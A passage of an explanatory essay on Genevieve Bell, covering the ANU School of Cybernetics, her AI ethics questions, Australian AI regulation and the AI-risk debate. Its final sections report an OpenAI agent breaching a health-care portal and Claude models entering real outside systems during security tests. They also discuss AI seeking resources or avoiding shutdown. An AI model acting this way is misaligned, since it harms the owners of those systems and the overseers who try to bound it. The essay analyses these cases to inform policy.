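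In 2021 the institute became the School of Cybernetics, which Bell described as ANU's first new school in 40 years. The school took over the degree, now called the Master of Applied Cybernetics.

The school has since begun teaching people who aren't enrolled at the university. *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2025) describes My First LLM, a hands-on workshop on how large language models work, for teachers, high school students and public servants. In 2026 the staff also taught how the models work without using computers, including to political scientists. Katherine Daniell, one of Bell's co-authors from 2019, now directs the school. In October 2026 it held a public showcase of the latest projects by its master's students. So the school has continued through Bell's departure as vice-chancellor, though judging by its 2026 news, much of its outreach is now about explaining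 language models.

### What the school cost

In 2025, during the dispute over Bell's cuts to the rest of the university, journalists began to examine the school's finances. *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*, in the newsletter The Hare Report, used confidential documents to report that in 2023 the school had the equivalent of 28.2 full-time students, total revenue of A$258,000 from fees, philanthropy and research, and expenses of A$7 million. According to the documents, the school spent A$237,000 per student and received about A$9,000.

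The advertised fee was A$39,925, so the year's revenue equalled fewer than seven full fees. Scholarships may explain much of that, but an ANU spokesperson declined to say how many students had one. Even if all 28.2 students had paid in full, the school would have collected about A$1.1 million, roughly a sixth of its costs. Cost per student is a harsh measure because the school also did research and public work, but the A$258,000 in revenue already includes outside money for those activities.

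The other complaint was about marks. *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, an investigation by the student newspaper Woroni, used figures from a whistleblower. Distinctions made up 7 per cent of results and credits 2 per cent, and nobody failed or received a simple pass, which leaves about 91 per cent for high distinction, the top grade. All 16 students in the first group received high distinctions, and all held tax-free scholarships of A$50,000. ANU told Woroni that small cohorts "often have higher grades".

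The university's reply is plausible. A generous scholarship for 16 places would attract strong applicants, and teachers can give a small class a lot of help. But when nearly everyone gets the top mark, an employer can't use the marks to tell graduates apart, and the school can't use them to show that its teaching works. Claire Fenwicke (2025), who edits the news site Region Canberra, filed a freedom of information request that August for student, staff and scholarship numbers and any communications about whether to investigate the marking.

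What graduates do next would be better evidence. An early version of Woroni's report raised concern about how many stayed at ANU for further study, and compared this with a global review in which 17 per cent of students stayed at their own institution. Staying on makes sense if a field is new and needs teachers, but it does little to show that power companies or government departments want cybernetic practitioners, which was the point of founding a branch of engineering.

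### Questions without pass marks

The framework has a similar gap. Bell gives questions but no measurements, and no score below which a team should stop. A company could answer all six questions at length and still release a dangerous product. She seems to have seen the need for something firmer. At the 2018 conference she asked, "what is the moral equivalent of the L plate?", referring to the sign that learner drivers display in Australia. Learners remove the plate after passing a test, but Bell has not said what the test for an AI system would be.

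Her defenders can reply that the questions are for an earlier stage, when a team is still deciding what to build and what to test. Bell gave a good example in 2018. Suppose a government used past salaries to build a tool for setting fair pay. The tool could match its data perfectly and still set women's pay at 70 to 80 cents for each dollar a man earns, because that is how women have been paid. It would pass a test of accuracy, and only someone who had asked what the tool was for would see that accuracy was the wrong test.

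She also described German guidelines that would keep driverless cars off the roads until they met a safety standard for pedestrians, rather than for the people inside. Here a question about indicators did lead to a requirement. Bell's questions help with choosing the standard, but somebody still had to decide how many injuries were acceptable, how to count them and who could refuse permission.

The specialists who might do that work are still organizing it. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), from the American non-profit research organization MITRE, compared existing frameworks as a first step towards a standard set of assurance concepts. It would therefore be unfair to blame Bell for lacking agreed measures in 2017. But the school has since had several years and a staff of engineers, so it is fairer to ask why it has not attached tests to its questions for at least one kind of system, such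 as lifts.

In September 2026 the ANU School of Cybernetics marked the centenary of the British management theorist Stafford Beer with a deck of cards. Beer's best-known maxim is that the purpose of a system is what it does, whatever its designers say they intended. A team could apply this by writing down its intent and indicators before launch, then comparing them with the results a year later. If a building's owner had promised that a new lift system would save energy and the electricity bill went up, the team would have to change either the software or its account of what the system is for.

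## What has she said about AI risk and regulation, and how well does it hold up?

Other people have to decide which answers to Bell's questions are good enough. For many AI systems, governments make that decision, and she has twice helped write expert advice for Australia's government. Both reports had several authors, so they show what she was willing to endorse, but her interviews and essays are a better guide to her own views.

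### Two reports for government

*The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy et al., 2019) is a report for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), which combines four national academies spanning the sciences, engineering and the humanities. The National Science and Technology Council and the Chief Scientist commissioned it. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, and Neil Levy, a philosopher, led a group of seven that also included Bell, Anthony Elliott, James Maclaurin, Iven Mareels and Fiona Wood.

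They expected AI to improve health care, government services and disaster response. They named unemployment and lethal autonomous weapons among the global risks. They also warned that if Australia failed to prepare, it would rely more on imported systems that might not suit local conditions.

Walsh and colleagues thought existing law on human rights, privacy and data security could cover much of AI, and wanted to change it only where necessary. They expected problems with liability, because lawyers usually treat an AI system as a tool and hold whoever controls it responsible. As systems make more decisions by themselves, it becomes harder to say who that is. They saw one possible model in New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which pays injured people without asking who was at fault.

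They also proposed a national framework and an independent body to lead the work. This body might make and enforce rules, monitor companies and settle disputes, as well as foster innovation and research partnerships. One organization would find it hard to do all this, because a regulator sometimes has to refuse permission to firms that an industry promoter is trying to help. The authors left open whether to create a new body or expand an existing one, such as Data61.

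Parts of the framework sound like Bell. It covers cyber-physical systems and advises government buyers to consider how technology interacts with social systems and the law. But the report has seven authors, so these ideas shouldn't be credited to her alone.

The second report took much less time. In February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the industry and science minister, Ed Husic, asked the National Science and Technology Council for advice on generative AI. Bell was then a member of the prime minister's science council, according to Gibb (2023). The response, *Generative AI*, came in March. Its lead authors were Bell, Julian Thomas, Jean Burgess and Shazia Sadiq, who drew on 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers.

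The minister asked about the opportunities and risks of large language models, and of related models that also handle images and sound, over the next two, five and ten years. He also asked how other advanced economies had responded since ChatGPT appeared.

Bell and colleagues saw opportunities in fields including banking, education and the creative industries. They described risks ranging from faults in the models to wider effects on society and the economy. They also found that a few large companies, mostly American, held most of the resources needed for generative AI, and that this concentration posed risks for Australia. Australia had strengths in computer vision, robotics and AI governance, but was relatively weak in large language models.

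That last finding makes both industry policy and regulation harder. A country can set rules for a model it didn't build, but to check whether the company is following them, its officials need access to the model and staff who understand it.

### Regulation and sovereign capability

Speaking for herself, Bell has supported regulation for years. When the host of Seriously Social suggested in mid-2020 that there was a place for it, she replied, "Oh, absolutely." She pointed out that driverless cars have to obey existing car safety rules. But she thought privacy law had fallen behind, since someone using a contact-tracing app could violate another person's privacy without meaning to. She also wanted regulators and policymakers to learn more about the technology.

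This is close to the position in the 2019 report, but her 2017 suggestion of testing algorithms before release was stricter. Testing before release means a company has to satisfy a regulator first, whereas privacy law often depends on someone complaining after the harm has happened. She did not say in either statement which approach should apply to a general-purpose system such as a chatbot.

She has also suggested limits on how much people automate. In her 2021 essay for Griffith Review, she cited an estimate that data centres used more than 200 terawatt hours of electricity a year, about 1 per cent of world demand. In Thriving on Overload's September 2023 podcast interview, *Genevieve Bell on the history and relevance of Cybernetics*, she said people might have to choose what to automate because there wasn't enough electricity or water to automate everything. She was pleased that the debate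 about generative AI had paid more attention to energy than earlier debates about technology.

Sovereign capability means a country's ability to build, run or govern a technology without depending on foreign firms or states. In 2017 Bell proposed building Australian algorithms, but her main practical contribution has been training people. She told Thriving on Overload that the federal government had founded ANU to build national capability, and that her school had the same mission. She called the school's master's programme "tiny", with 15 to 20 students a year. That could supply a regulator with some useful staff, but a national AI industry would need far more.

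All these statements date from before January 2024, when Bell became vice-chancellor, so they don't respond to the choices the government has made since.

### What the government did

Husic published the generative AI report in June 2023 together with a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which cited it. This is the clearest evidence that Bell's advice reached policy. The discussion paper opened a public consultation on whether Australia needed new rules.

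In September 2024 Husic proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have to test their systems, keep records, allow for human control and give people a way to challenge decisions. The government also published a voluntary standard and asked whether the mandatory guardrails should go into existing laws or a new act. Later that year an Australian Senate committee considered the issue from the industry's perspective. *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of its report, describes a possible mix of AI-specific laws and support such as funding, infrastructure and training.

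Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, dropped the mandatory guardrails in his National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan relied mainly on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise them. *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks*, a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, called this reliance "a structural gamble", warning that some risks affect privacy, competition, employment and national security at once, and that Australia might end up with rules written elsewhere.

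The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a broader approach in 2026, promising an Office of AI, a single national framework and AI standards. Until then, according to *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future* by the law firm Corrs, the main instruments were the voluntary standard and official guidance, neither of which was binding.

Albanese also said that attracting investment in frontier AI was the best path to sovereignty. According to Open Forum's *In search of sovereign AI capability*, this means building data centres in Australia to train models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which all belong to American companies. Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* includes a warning that Australia could supply the land, electricity and water while others kept the technology and the control. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work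 for Australia’s interests* welcomed the Office of AI but also called for research funding, powerful computers and skilled workers.

A foreign-owned data centre would do little to reduce the concentration that Bell and her co-authors described in 2023, and it would use the electricity and water that she said were scarce. The government could still gain some control by attaching conditions to the investment.

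A parliamentary committee has since proposed safety checks on AI companies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's health care system, which became public only in September. The joint committee on AI, set up in August, sent its early advice to Albanese on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents. The committee also wanted Australia's security agencies to get early access to new models before companies could train them in the country.

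The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's letter. Walsh, the co-chair of the 2019 report, had written in The Guardian that the committee should have asked OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, harder questions. Brookes's *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (2026) reports that when Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions. Duniam's complaint lends some support to Bell's view that policymakers need people who can tell them what to ask.

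The committee delivered its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations, including a new safety regulator and payments for copyright holders, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Only the government and parliament can decide whether to create the regulator.

The safety regulator resembles the independent body that Bell and her co-authors suggested in 2019, and the December 2025 plan is in line with their preference for existing law. Many people were making the same proposals, so these similarities are not evidence of influence.

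### Extinction and the research agenda

Bell's view of AI risk starts from her claim, made to Thriving on Overload, that "AI was never a technology; it was always a research agenda." She stressed that two of the four men behind the 1956 agenda were leading figures at big computer and telephone companies, and two were young academics looking for partners in industry. She argued that knowing this makes AI seem less inevitable, because particular people chose the agenda for their own reasons and others can choose differently.

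In the Griffith Review essay she wrote that AI is "not one AI so much as many", and she gave examples from power grids to food supply chains. On this view, whether AI will destroy humanity depends on which system people mean, who runs it and what they have connected it to.

In *Genevieve Bell*, an interview for The Observer (Tucker, 2016), she said she suspected that anxiety about AI is really about what it reveals about us. She was more cautious on Seriously Social in 2020, saying that fears of technology "are not irrational", given what people did with it in the 20th century, and that there were good reasons to be careful with systems that can spread so quickly. She objected to treating AI as either a menace or a saviour, because people who hear the first story can dismiss real worries as Hollywood, and people who hear the second stop looking for problems. She also cited the Japanese roboticist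 Masahiro Mori, who observed that humans, not robots, had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Bell has also addressed extinction, the subject of Wild's podcast episode *Genevieve Bell*, which covered calls for a global pause as well. When she dismissed the killer-robot story to Gibb, she added that the future was "absolutely makeable", but she did not discuss the technical arguments for the danger or say how likely she thought it was.

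The 2019 report was more specific. Walsh and colleagues wrote that most commentators thought an uncontrolled super-AI could one day pose some threat to human existence, but called this "well beyond the timeframe" of their report. The series was meant to guide decisions over the following decade, so they were placing the danger after about 2029.

The best argument for Bell's position is that it identifies where people can act. An AI system can only do serious damage if someone has built it, supplied its electricity, connected it to other systems and failed to switch it off. At each of these points, a company or government can refuse or set conditions. Predicting that disaster is inevitable makes those decisions look pointless and flatters the companies by presenting their products as all-powerful. Officials who spend their time on a hypothetical superintelligence also have less time to deal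 with a biased pay tool or an insecure health portal.

People who put loss of control first can accept nearly all of this. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Developers train a model by rewarding it for results, and they can't fully check what it has learned to aim for. A capable system with the wrong aim may do better at it by gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, whatever the aim is, so concern about losing control doesn't depend on a robot that hates people. Mori's point about Hiroshima doesn't extend to such a system, because a bomb can't work around the people guarding it.

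Cybernetics has its own version of this argument. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't effectively interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He worried that a machine might act too fast for its operators to correct it.

The two sides therefore disagree most about feedback. Bell's approach assumes that people will notice when a system goes wrong and change it, as they did with steam engines and railways. People could not learn in this way from a failure that left nobody able to change the system.

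### Proofs and break-ins

In February 2021, Bell wrote that "the AI that was promised in 1956 has not emerged". This was fair at the time. One goal of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop was to make machines use language, and the language models of 2021 often could not sustain an argument for more than a few paragraphs.

By December 2026 the judgement was out of date. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the release. The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Leading mathematicians had tried and failed to solve these problems.

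The proofs don't undermine her historical argument, since a research agenda can succeed and still have left out people and the environment. They do weaken the idea that AI is many systems. A lift controller and a mining truck are separate machines with separate faults, but the same general-purpose model can write proofs, answer customers and run other software. A dangerous tendency in that model may appear in thousands of products at once. This is the same concentration as in 2023, and it means a regulator has to examine the underlying model as well as each use of it.

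The proofs make it unwise to rely on the 2019 assumption that very capable AI was a problem for a later decade. They are not evidence that a model will escape human control, since proving a theorem is a task with a clear answer that a computer can check.

The break-ins of 2026 are a more direct test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet.

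Much of this supports Bell. People chose the test, wrote the misleading instructions and failed to check the connection. An engineer who had asked where the system's boundaries were and what else it could reach might have prevented all four incidents. The models had no special power to escape, and the test environment they got out of was not sealed.

Yet the set-up explains only part of what happened. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged this behaviour misaligned. If a human security tester hired to attack a practice network saw signs that it belonged to a real company, most employers would expect the tester to stop and ask. Fixing the connection would have kept the models out of those systems, but it would not have made them more careful the next time someone made a mistake.

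Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and the models were doing the tasks they had been given, so the incidents are poor evidence that AI systems are already trying to take power. People who worry about control also make a more modest claim, for which the incidents are good evidence, that training does not reliably produce the conduct developers want, even when they have set out to test it. Bell's questions about limits and overrides would lead a team to ask who can stop a model, but the team would not learn from them how to train one that stops by itself.

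Her approach is stronger on the aftermath of the OpenAI breach, which the public learned of about three months later. Kwon apologized to the committee and said OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could halt training if a model used the internet improperly. He also told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents in Australia, according to Xinhua.
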